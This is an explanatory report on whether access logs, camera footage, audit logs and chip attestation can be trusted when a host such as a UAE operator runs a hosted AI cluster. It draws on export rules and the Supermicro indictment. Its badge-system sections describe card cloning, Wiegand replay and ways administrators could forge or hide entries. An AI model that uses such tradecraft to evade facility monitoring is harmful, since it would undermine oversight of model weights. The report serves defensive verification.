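# How far access logs and attestation records can be trusted when the host runs the facility

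## Who keeps the records of a hosted AI cluster

A hosted AI cluster is a group of servers with specialized AI chips that one organization houses and runs for another. This arrangement is common in cloud computing, but it becomes riskier when the tenant loads the weights of a valuable model, the large file of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies that file has the model. A company can post its own guards if it keeps the weights in its own building, but if it rents capacity abroad, it learns what happened in the host's building mostly from records, most of which the host makes and keeps.

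In a hypothetical example, a company in California runs its newest model on a cluster outside Abu Dhabi. One morning its engineers notice that a server dropped off the network at 2:10 a.m. local time and came back forty minutes later. The operator's maintenance ticket lists the cause as a loose cable, which can be fixed without opening the server's case. That is probably true, since cables often work loose in a hall with thousands of machines. But the company wants to know whether anyone did open the case, who it was, and what else they did. It had no one on site, so it asks the operator for the night's records and receives them by noon.

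### The parties and what each controls

The host operator runs the facility. It hires the technicians and guards, issues the badges, administers the machines and owns the network that carries every message in or out. Neither the weight owner nor the chip vendor has staff on site. The weight owner, here the California company, controls the model and the software it chooses to load, and has whatever rights it wrote into the contract. The chip vendor controls what it built into the chip before shipping, including a secret key that lets it recognize its own products remotely.

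The United States decides who may buy the chips, and it keeps an export control officer in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE government makes the laws the operator works under and, like any government in its own territory, can order a company to admit people or to keep quiet about it.

In practice, ownership blurs these distinctions. The best-known Emirati operator is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). A host operator in the UAE can also be a subsidiary of an American cloud company, but its guards and technicians still live and work under Emirati law. In both cases the weight owner, the chip vendor and the US government are outside verifiers, meaning they must judge from records what happened inside the facility.

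### Four kinds of record

Four kinds of record bear on the question of who touched a machine.

| Record | What it captures | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Badge log | Which card a reader accepted or refused, at which door and at what time | Door controllers and the operator's access-control server |
| Camera footage | Whatever passed in front of a lens | A recorder on site, until newer footage overwrites it |
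| Administrator audit log | Logins, commands and changes, including those of the people who run the machines | The machine itself, and often a log server that the operator runs |
| Attestation report | Which chip this is and what software it has loaded, signed with a key inside the chip | The chip makes it on request, and whoever asked can keep a copy |

The first three come entirely from the operator's equipment. The chip signs the attestation report with its own key, which the vendor certifies, but the chip sits in the operator's rack and sends the report over the operator's network.

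In the Abu Dhabi case, the badge log might list one technician's card at the hall door at 2:04. The footage might show a person from behind at the right rack. The audit log might contain a shutdown command, and an attestation report from later that morning might list exactly the software the company expects. These records are consistent with a loose cable, but also with many other explanations, because none of them directly shows whether anyone opened the server. Some servers have a switch that detects when the case is opened, but it records this in a log that the operator's administrators can usually access.

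### What G42 promises

Operators already offer records like these as a large part of their assurance to foreign customers and governments. In announcing its Assurance Compute Framework, G42 says it keeps its advanced US chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls it developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. The controls include physical and logical access restrictions, personnel screening, segregation of systems, and "continuous monitoring and logging". G42 says it intends to develop the framework, which would add checks on where the chips are and who physically holds them, along with cryptographic tracking of how the clusters use their computing capacity.

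Semafor reported in October 2025 that G42 collects telemetry on everything that happens inside the facilities, closely enough to notice swings in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model. G42 keeps the computing hardware physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so that an intruder who takes over a camera cannot move into a server. This separation also gives an outside verifier a limited benefit. Footage and machine logs come from different systems, so a false account would have to match in both, but G42 runs both systems.

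G42's commitments are weakest on logging. It promises regulators "structured engagement channels" and continuous visibility, but its announcement does not specify whether an outsider would receive raw logs, a summary or a dashboard, how soon they would receive it, or who would hold the keys that sign the logs. A log that the operator streams to its customer every minute is much better evidence than the same log handed over the next day, but "continuous monitoring and logging" could describe either.

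### Where the US rules stand

Washington could settle some of this by prescribing the records. Its published rules are mostly about other things.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, moved the UAE into a favored group of countries. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets UAE government agencies, eight US companies with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, receive advanced AI chips without individual licenses. The approval of the two Emirati companies expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule's record-keeping provisions concern shipments and cover export filings and keeping export records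 for five years. The rule contains no request for badge logs, footage, audit logs or attestation reports. The address column beside G42 and Core42 reads "reserved", so the published approval applies to the companies without identifying a building.

The second change came on November 19, 2026, when an interim final rule on remote access took effect. Its stated purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. Export rules had left this route open because the Bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

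Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip throughput. Nvidia's H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The control applies worldwide and also covers a data center that changes its customers after the chips arrive. A separate part of the rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not for the UAE.

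The four main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the rule do not include a duty to keep access logs or supply attestation reports. But the rule does create a demand for evidence, because it requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers" (quoted in Johnson's 2026 article *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). US export law also defines "knowledge" broadly, to include an awareness that a violation is highly probable, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). An exporter who wants to show that a facility stayed under the threshold will need to know how much computing power each tenant used, and in most facilities the obvious source is the operator's own systems.

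More detailed conditions exist but are not public. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, contingent on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Two months later, the Middle East Institute's memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish those requirements, which implies that it had not. The July rule does not include them either. They may well call for access logs, or even attestation, but outsiders cannot tell. It is also unclear how far the conditions for those sales apply to chips that G42 may now receive without a license. Morgan Lewis says controls are generally applied country by country or case by case. The unpublished terms are of little help to a weight owner negotiating its own contract.

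Earlier rules came closer to a public standard for the building itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centers get approval in advance, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the Bureau wanted high standards of physical and cyber security at the sites. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, added baseline security obligations to that program. They were due to take effect in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it. That rule also ended the data center program, according to an investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion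 Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), which is the only source for this detail.

### Hashes, signatures, keys and nonces

Without a public standard, an outside verifier has only its contract and a few cryptographic tools, and people often overestimate what those tools can do.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one digit in a badge log with a million entries gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the first one's hash. If the operator sends the California company a hash of Monday's log on Monday night, the company can check on Friday whether the file it has is the one that existed on Monday, but not whether that file was accurate.

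Digital signatures rely on a pair of keys, which are large numbers with a mathematical link. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

and anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone with use of the private key signed exactly that message. In practice the signer usually signs a hash of the message, which is shorter. A valid signature therefore ties a statement to a key. Whether the statement is true is another matter, and so is the question of who could use the key. If the key sits on the operator's badge server, a signed entry means that the operator's server vouched for it, and a dishonest operator could have the server vouch for a false one. If the key sits inside a chip, and the vendor has certified the matching public key, the operator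 has a much harder job. That is most of the appeal of attestation, although researchers with physical access to machines have managed to produce false reports.

A signature also never goes stale. An operator could save a clean attestation report from March and present it in December, and the signature would still verify. The defense is a nonce, a random number that the verifier picks and uses once. The verifier sends the nonce *n*, and the chip signs the report and the nonce together:

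*s* = Sign(private key, *m* ‖ *n*)

where ‖ means that one follows the other. Nobody could have guessed *n* beforehand (for a 256-bit nonce the odds are one in 2²⁵⁶), so the chip must have signed after the verifier sent it. This property is called freshness. It covers the moment of asking and little else. If the California company sends its nonce at nine in the morning, it gets a sound answer about what software the server has loaded at nine, and it still has to find out from somewhere else what happened to the case at 2:10.

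### The operator's interest in honest records

Gulf operators have commercial reasons to keep accurate records, and there is no reason to presume that they, or any other operators, falsify them. G42 won export licenses and a partnership with Microsoft because of its security measures, according to Semafor, and it cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 as part of the same commitment to American technology. Its current approval is due to expire in April 2027, so it has a great deal to lose if a falsified log is discovered. The host government has a stake as well. *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the UAE's minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, treated the July decision as recognition of the country's export-control and compliance framework. A scandal at one facility would damage that standing for every operator in the country.

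Even an honest operator benefits from records it could not have faked, because a log it could have edited will not clear its name if someone accuses it of letting an intruder into the hall. The law firm Morgan Lewis already warns data centers not to rely on unsupported self-certifications from counterparties, because a signature alone cannot outweigh other signs of a violation.

An operator follows these incentives in most years, but they are weakest in the cases a weight owner fears most. The operator's own government might order it to act against the owner, or a copy of the weights might be worth more than the hosting contract. A single bribed technician may not care about the contract at all. The question for each kind of record is therefore whether the operator, or somebody who could command it, could hide a night's activity at the Abu Dhabi site by forging the records, suppressing them,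 or bypassing the sensors so that every remaining entry was true.

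## Forging a record, suppressing it and avoiding it

Suppose that someone at the Abu Dhabi site did open the server at 2:10 and did not want the California company to know. They could have forged a record by inventing an entry or falsifying a real one. The maintenance ticket would be a forgery if its author knew there was no loose cable. They could also have suppressed a record by deleting, withholding or delaying it, or by stopping a working sensor from making it, for example by unplugging a camera at 2:00 that would have filmed the visit. Or they could have avoided the records by acting where no sensor or log would capture it. If no camera covers the back of the racks and the server has no case switch, a person working there leaves no record to edit or delete, and everything the company receives at noon can be true.

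A forged entry has to agree with every other record of the same moment, and the forger may not know about all of them. Suppressing an entry leaves a gap, which the company can notice if it knew to expect an entry there. Avoiding the record leaves neither an inconsistency nor a gap, so the company cannot find it by studying the logs. It would have to examine the building and the machines to work out what they would fail to record.

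### From the event to the reader

A record passes through several stages before it reaches the company. When a technician holds a card to the hall door at 2:04, the event is a person going through a doorway. The sensor is the card reader, which picks up the card's number. A controller, a small computer that serves the door, decides whether to unlock it and writes an entry. The entry goes to a store, the operator's access-control server. Somebody then exports the night's entries to a file, and the person who reads it, an engineer in California, draws a conclusion.

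| Link | Who controls it | Forging | Suppressing | Routing around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | People in the building, under the operator's rules | Staging a scene for the sensor | Nothing exists yet to suppress | Using an entrance that has no sensor |
| Sensor | Operator | Feeding it a false input | Switching it off | Doing something it cannot detect |
| Controller | Operator or its contractor | Inventing an entry or falsifying its time | Dropping entries | Opening the door by a means it does not log |
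| Store | Operator | Altering entries | Deleting entries | No longer possible |
| Export | Operator | Editing the copy | Leaving entries out, or sending the file late | No longer possible |
| Reader | Outside verifier | Writing a false report on a true log | Ignoring what the log contains | No longer possible |

The operator controls nearly everything up to the last row. An attestation report is a partial exception, because the vendor's chip acts as both sensor and controller.

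A hash or signature protects a record only from the point where it is computed. A hash that the operator's server sends out at midnight protects the stored log and its exports from then on, but it doesn't cover anything that happened earlier at the door, the reader or the controller. Signing each entry in the controller starts the protection one step closer to the event, provided that the operator cannot use the controller's key for anything else.

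### Five properties of a good record

An outside verifier wants five things from a record, and each failure attacks different ones.

| Property | Meaning | What breaks it | What cryptography adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record comes from the source it names | Forging, by inventing an entry | A signature ties the entry to a key |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since | Forging, by altering an entry | A hash or signature exposes the change |
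| Completeness | Nothing is missing that the installed sensors and logs made, or would have made if left running | Suppression | Numbered, linked entries expose some deletions |
| Freshness | The record describes the present and is not an old one replayed | Delay, or passing off an old record as new | A nonce, if the device can answer one |
| Coverage | The share of relevant events, doors, machines and accounts that produce a record at all | Nothing has to break it: routing around exploits what it lacks | Almost nothing |

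Cryptography does little for coverage because every cryptographic check needs a record to work on. If a badge log skips from entry 5117 to entry 5119, the company can ask for entry 5118. But someone who comes in through a door without a reader creates no entry, so the numbering has no gap.

Stating coverage as a percentage can also mislead. Suppose a site has card readers on 38 of its 40 doors, which is 95 percent coverage. A technician who chose doors at random would leave an entry 95 percent of the time. Someone who knew the floor plan and wanted to stay out of the log would use the other two doors, and would leave no entries on any route those doors open up. A verifier therefore gains more from a list of what the site does not record than from another layer of signatures on the existing records.

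### Four hard cases

Whether someone has forged a record or avoided it can depend on whether the entry identifies a card or a person. Suppose a technician borrows a colleague's badge and opens the hall door at 2:04. If the log lists only the card number, the entry is true, and the technician has avoided being recorded because the reader can't detect who is carrying the card. But if the system prints the cardholder's name beside the number, the exported log falsely places the colleague at the door, and the technician has forged an entry without touching the log. It is therefore safer to treat every badge entry as evidence of which card was used, not who used it.

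A photograph of a real server can mislead if it was taken in the wrong building. The image may be unaltered and may even carry a valid signature from the camera. The forgery is in the caption or accompanying email if either gives the location as the Abu Dhabi hall. If the operator omits the location and lets the company assume the photograph was taken there, no entry is false.

Maintenance modes are hard to classify because their use can be legitimate. Suppose an administrator puts a server into a mode that turns off its audit log for fifty minutes, as the contract allows, and the log accurately records the start and end. This is still suppression under the definition above, which applies whenever a working log is stopped, whatever the motive. One could argue that the contract only limited the log's coverage, because it never required logging during maintenance. Either way, the company knows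 equally little about those fifty minutes, and anyone who wanted to act unobserved would do so then.

A log that arrives three days late with every entry intact is complete, but it was suppressed for those three days, and the company has lost the chance to react in time. The company also has only the operator's word that the log is intact, unless it received a hash on the night the entries were made.

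### The Supermicro indictment

A US criminal case shows several of these failures, although it concerns warehouses rather than a working data center. Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York made public an indictment of three people with ties to the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

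According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three people conspired to send servers to China without the required US export licenses. A Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, allegedly ordered the servers as if for its own use. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Company-1, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

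As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to the indictment described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, managing the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space for what it was buying.

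Because the real servers were gone, prosecutors allege, the group also set out thousands of "dummy" servers for auditors to see. These were non-working physical replicas, placed where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reported from the indictment that Sun once sent photographs and videos of staged servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

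Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the Commerce Department checked whether the exported servers were at the locations listed in the paperwork. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked the dummies and used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies. They then repacked everything in the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them, and the Justice Department published stills. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

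Most of this remains allegation. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and in June his trial was postponed to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). On December 8 prosecutors announced an updated indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman accused of using his companies as a front for orders from customers in China and from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Shao and Chang are at large (AFP, 2026, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has argued that the accused deceived the company too.

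### Accurate checklists and surviving footage

If the allegations are right, an inspector who walked through the warehouse and copied down serial numbers could have made an accurate checklist that led everyone to a false conclusion. Each sticker is itself a record, made by the manufacturer to identify one machine, and the group allegedly forged that record by moving the sticker to another object before any auditor wrote anything down. Signing the checklist, hashing it and sending it to Washington within the minute would have preserved the list without revealing that the stickers had been moved.

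A better inspection tests something that a replica cannot imitate. The dummies did not work, so switching one on would have exposed it. An inspector does not need to test many machines. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is fake and the inspector tests *n* machines at random, the chance of missing every fake is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With half the stock fake and five machines tested, that chance is about 3 percent. The formula does not hold if the host chooses which machines are tested.

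Megaspeed limited what Nvidia could inspect at its data centers in Malaysia in 2025, by the account Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the US Senate in December 2026. Nvidia's staff visited the data centers and reported no evidence to support claims that chips were going to China, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). But some equipment was still in boxes, and *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let the visitors look inside certain ones. The staff's finding may have been accurate about the equipment they saw, but it did not cover the closed boxes. Nvidia's general counsel treated the refusal as a warning and stopped sales to Megaspeed that summer, which seems the right response to a host that limits an inspection during the visit.

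The surveillance footage is more encouraging. People who allegedly took care over serial-number stickers worked in front of cameras, and the recording survived the inspection and became evidence against them. To hide an event completely, a host has to deal with every record of it, including those nobody thought about. However, the Justice Department has not identified the owner of the cameras. If they belonged to a landlord or a neighbor, the case supports using instruments outside the host's control. If they belonged to Company-1, somebody simply forgot to erase the footage, and a more careful host would not forget. The evidence is also biased, since schemes that left no record are unlikely to reach a court.

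### Rogue employees and dishonest operators

Most security products are designed to guard against a rogue employee inside an honest organization. To keep an administrator who copies a file from erasing the trace, they send the log to a second server that the administrator cannot change, and they alert a security team. Some systems also require a colleague to approve any risky command. These defenses would help the California company against a bribed technician in Abu Dhabi, but they all rely on somebody else at the operator being honest and free to act.

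If the operator is dishonest, that person may not exist. The same management employs the administrator, the colleague who approves commands and the security team, and it owns the second server. It can tell all of them that the 2:10 visit was a confidential repair. An order from the host government has the same effect, even if the management is honest and would rather refuse, because it applies to the whole organization. An outside verifier has to plan for both possibilities, and a certificate that the operator has excellent controls over its own staff is weak evidence against either.

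In the Supermicro case, the accused within Supermicro were rogue insiders, if the company's account is right, though unusually senior ones. Compliance staff stopped shipments for a time, and the accused had to work around them. At Company-1, prosecutors allege, the executives themselves took part. Nobody there had a reason to stop the dummy servers from being set up, and the firm had rented the warehouse that the inspectors came to see. Company-1 was therefore much closer to a dishonest host operator.

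Unlike a lone technician, a dishonest operator usually needs other people's help. Guards, administrators and managers each have to take part, or at least believe a cover story, and any of them may talk later. How many people it needs depends on how the site divides the work. To judge a control, the California company can list everyone who would have to cooperate to defeat it, then check whom they answer to. If the badge administrator, the camera operator and the head of security all take orders from one director, the company should count them as one person.

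## Badge logs and door controllers

It may take only one person to make the badge log misleading. The administrator of a badge system can usually issue cards, choose which doors they open and set which events the system records. At the Abu Dhabi site, that administrator works for the host operator, so the California company needs to know how much it could learn from the 2:04 entry even if nobody had interfered, and how easily somebody could have interfered.

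### From the card to the report

*The anatomy of an access control reader* (Jones, Williams and Anthi, 2026) describes the chain of reader, controller and server behind the 2:04 entry as the usual arrangement. The server holds the master database of cards, people, permissions and past events, and administrators manage it through a program called the client.

In one common format, the reader sends the controller a 26-bit number. Two bits detect transmission errors, and the other 24 hold a facility code and a card number. When the number arrives at 2:04, the controller checks whether the number is known, whether it may open this door at this hour, and whether the door also requires a PIN or a fingerprint. It uses a local copy of the permissions from the server. If everything is in order, the controller releases the lock, and a switch in the door frame registers the door opening and closing.

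| Part | What happens at 2:04 | What it typically records |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Transmits its number | Nothing |
| Reader | Passes the number to the controller | Nothing |
| Controller | Checks the number, releases the lock, monitors the door switch | Card number, door, time, and whether it granted access; door opened and closed |
| Server | Receives the controller's events | The same events, linked to a cardholder's name |
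| Client | Produces a report | Whichever events the administrator selected |

The card and the controller use only card numbers, and the server later looks up the name in its database. If the operator reassigns a card number on Wednesday, a report run on Thursday could show the new holder at the door on Monday, unless the software saved the name with the original event. The company should therefore ask for the card numbers and a dated list of who held each one.

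Many doors have only a push-button on the inside, so the controller can record that somebody left but not who. The log then shows that the technician's card was used at the hall door at 2:04, but not whether the person carrying it was still inside at 2:10. A reader on the hall door also doesn't record which of several thousand servers anyone went to.

A log entry that appears a day late may have an innocent cause. Some locks work without a network connection and store their events until they next connect, as Stockenreitner and Schober explain in *Hands-Free Lockpicking*. The company can check whether a late entry came from such a lock if it has a list of the doors that use them.

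### What a card number proves

Because the controller checks a number rather than a person, the easiest way to impersonate someone is to borrow or steal their card, as Jones and colleagues point out. That takes no equipment. Copying the card takes more effort, and how much depends mostly on the card's age.

Proximity cards, in use since the 1980s, contain no secret. They transmit their number in plain text whenever they are near a reader, so anyone who has the number can make a copy that the reader cannot distinguish from the original. Magnetic stripes have the same weakness. LEGIC Prime, a card common in German-speaking countries, relied on secret checksums but had no secret keys.

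MIFARE Classic, the most widely used contactless smart card in the world by 2008, used keys, but its proprietary cipher was weak, and researchers reconstructed it from the chip. HID, the largest maker of readers, derived the keys of its original iCLASS cards from one master key, which researchers recovered from a reader.

Newer cards are much more secure. The card and the reader each prove that they hold the right key without transmitting it, and the proof changes every time, so a recording of one exchange can't be reused. An attack on the first generation of DESFire cards succeeded, but it required laboratory equipment and many measurements. As of January 2024, Jones and colleagues knew of no published attack on the later DESFire generations or on HID's Seos cards.

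A site can buy these cards and still lose most of the benefit. Organizations expect to keep a badge system for seven to ten years and rarely replace every card at once, so many readers accept old formats alongside new ones. IPVM's *HID Standard Profile Makes 13.56 MHz SE / Seos As Vulnerable* (2023) reported that someone can copy the identity on a Seos card to an old-style proximity card, which HID readers in their standard configuration will accept. HID replied that it knew of no security incidents of this kind and recommends disabling unused formats. The California company can ask for a site where the old formats are off, though the operator could switch them back on.

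A badge office could order a duplicate of the technician's card instead of copying it, at least in the simpler formats. According to Jones and colleagues, card vendors still accept orders for a given facility code and card number without checking whether someone else already has that combination.

The wire between reader and controller is another weak point. The most common link, Wiegand, carries card numbers unencrypted. Anyone can buy a $35 device that captures those numbers and replays them to the controller. The controller then records an entry even if the card is somewhere else, so an unaltered log entry shows only that the controller received a number.

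A newer protocol, OSDP, can encrypt this link, and it polls the reader constantly so that a fault or tampering shows up quickly. Jones and colleagues think that inserting a device into an encrypted link would realistically take an installation engineer working for the attacker. That is a serious obstacle for a burglar but much less of one for the host operator, who hires the installation engineers.

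Even with perfect cards and wiring, three people can walk in on one badge. The log then contains one accurate entry, and the door switch registers one opening, perhaps a long one. The system doesn't count people, although camera footage of the doorway might show how many entered.

### What the operator can do with its own login

An operator that wanted to hide a visitor could use the client's intended functions without cloning anything. These include adding cardholders, setting permissions, configuring doors and managing other administrators.

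The simplest method is to issue a second card under the technician's record and give it to the visitor. The controller would grant access as usual, and the report would show the technician's name. If the visitor already had a card but no right to enter the hall, an administrator could grant that right at 2:00 and remove it at 3:00. A list of authorized people printed the next morning would then omit the visitor. Or the administrator could backdate the permission to January and leave it in place, so that the visit would look like routine work by someone with long-standing approval.

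The operator can also alter the events. Even if the client has no delete button, the operator owns the server and can edit the database directly with ordinary tools. If the events are numbered, deleting one leaves a gap unless the person who deleted it also renumbers the rest. Linking the events with hashes makes both the deletion and the renumbering detectable, provided that an outsider already holds a summary of the original log. The controller may also keep its own copy of recent events for a while, and the operator would have to change that copy too to hide the alteration.

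An administrator can hide entries by changing a door's settings, which leaves fewer records to remove afterward. They can schedule the hall door to stay unlocked from two to three in the morning, or set the system to ignore the door's switch during that hour. Sites do both for ordinary reasons such as deliveries, but people could then walk in without presenting a card, and the company would see the same exported events as if nobody had used the door.

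The company should therefore ask for the system's configuration and its history as well as the events: every door and its schedule, every period in which the system ignored a switch, every card including cancelled ones, and every administrator account. It should also ask which other systems can write to the database, because modern servers let outside software, such as a personnel system, add and remove cardholders automatically. The operator could falsify all of this too, but it would have to keep many more records consistent and probably involve more people.

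### When outsiders gained the same power

Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws that give outsiders the control over a badge system that its operator has by default. An early case involved PremiSys, IDenticard's badge system. *Multiple Premisys Identicard Vulnerabilities*, a January 2019 advisory from the security firm Tenable, describes a built-in administrator account whose password customers could not change. Anyone who knew the password and could reach the service could copy or modify the badge database. This included adding, changing and deleting users and assigning permissions, according to Duo's *Researchers uncover serious flaws in access management system*. IDenticard later fixed the flaw.

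A more recent case directly concerns the log. Stockenreitner and Schober of the security firm SEC Consult tested the exos 9300 badge system that their firm had left behind in its former Vienna office. The Swiss-based manufacturer dormakaba sells exos 9300 mainly to large European companies, including airport operators and energy providers.

Stockenreitner and Schober, in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Kaba exos 9300*, report that the server accepted invented access events, with dates in the past or the future, without checking whether they were valid. Another flaw let them change a door's displayed status, so that a guard's screen would show a closed door as open. NIST's *CVE-2025-59090 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry for the first flaw, confirms that the server required no login, so a log built this way cannot establish that a recorded event came from a door.

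Dormakaba said that several thousand customers were affected, and it fixed the flaws in version 4.4.1. The researchers first contacted the company in April 2024, but the public entry did not appear until January 2026. A weight owner who checks a host's badge system against published advisories will therefore miss some flaws that others already know about.

Other systems have had similar flaws. On July 23, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced an advisory on C-CURE 9000, a Johnson Controls badge system that Jones and colleagues name as one that governments use. According to the agency's summary, reproduced in Viry.cz's *CVE-2026-21655*, an attacker with network access could run their own code. In May, CISA's *ICSA-26-125-05* (2026) had described a flaw in another Johnson Controls badge system. A rogue employee would look for this sort of flaw because it let a standard user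 gain greater rights on the host machine.

Flaws in the controller matter more, because a controller can corrupt a record before the server receives it. Computer Weekly's *Researchers find eight CVEs in single building access system* describes how researchers at the security firm Trellix took control of a widely used door controller and showed in 2022 that they could unlock its doors and undermine the logging that should have recorded this. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities in HID Mercury Access Controllers Allow Hackers to Unlock Doors* reported that patches followed. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed a flaw in Johnson Controls' iSTAR Ultra controllers that gave an attacker who had logged in full control of the device, and a host that operates those controllers already has a login.

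Careless setup can leave a door controller open to attack even without a software flaw. The researcher Shawn Merdinger documented nearly 40 buildings with door controllers open to attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Researcher Says Healthcare Facility’s Doors Hackable for Over a Year*. Merdinger said one of them still had its factory password, so a stranger could have opened doors, changed staff privileges and learned when people came and went. The healthcare organization involved denied that the problem affected its facilities. SecurityWeek found the login page online but did not try the password.

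Patching protects an honest operator against intruders, including a government agency acting without the operator's permission. It doesn't stop a dishonest operator from falsifying entries, but it does remove an excuse. If the badge server has a known hole, the operator can blame any false entry on an unknown hacker, and the company will have trouble proving otherwise. A contract should therefore require current software even where the main worry is the operator itself.

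STIG Viewer's *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (2026) reproduces a US military checklist for rooms that hold classified material. The checklist rates poor protection of the badge and alarm servers as a high-severity failure because people could then enter undetected. The main alarm equipment must be in a room occupied around the clock, and only the staff who monitor or control the systems may enter unescorted. This works well for an organization that trusts those staff, but in Abu Dhabi they would be the operator's own guards.

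### Which countermeasures would stop the operator

Vendors and security manuals offer several ways to make badge records more reliable, but most of them protect the records well from a rogue employee and poorly from the employer.

| Countermeasure | Against a rogue employee | Against the host operator |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Stops most use of lent or cloned cards | Fails, because the operator enrolls the users |
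| Two-person entry | Stops someone acting alone | Fails if both people work for the operator |
| Anti-passback | Catches some shared cards and some people who follow others in | Fails, because the operator can reset or disable it |
| Door switches on a separate alarm system | Works unless the employee also controls the alarms | Helps only if an outsider receives the signals |
| Mirrored database | Works if the employee cannot change the copy | Exposes later changes if an outsider holds the copy, but not events that were false from the start |

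A biometric scanner compares a finger, hand or iris with a template, a set of measurements taken when the person enrolled. A US military specification published by WBDG, an online library of building standards, makes the templates part of the system's own database and lets the system manager or operator adjust how close a match must be. The host operator could enroll the visitor's finger under the technician's name, and the scanner, working as designed, would then match the visitor to the technician's record. The specification also requires the scanner to store a score for each match. These scores are worth requesting because a sudden shift in one person's scores might point to a different finger or a new template.

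Under two-person entry, the controller releases the lock only after two authorized people identify themselves. If one employee in 100 would take a bribe, the chance that two employees picked at random would both do so is 1 in 10,000. The protection is weaker in practice because a corrupt employee can look for a partner. Among 50 colleagues, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, although each approach risks exposure. If the controller checks only cards, the employee could also borrow a second card instead of finding a partner.

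Management can remove the protection altogether by giving both employees the same order. The rule would constrain the operator if the second person worked for the weight owner and nobody could open the door without them. But the operator configures the controller and probably holds a mechanical key, so the weight owner's employee would need an independent way to know that the door had opened.

Under anti-passback rules, a card that has been used to enter can't be used to enter again until it has been used to leave. This requires a reader at the exit, so the log records exits as well as entries. If the technician is inside and someone presents a clone of their card at the entrance, the controller refuses it and logs the attempt. The system can also detect someone who slipped in behind a colleague, because their card is read at the exit with no record of entry. People do this innocently often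 enough that administrators need a way to reset a card's status, which a dishonest administrator could also use.

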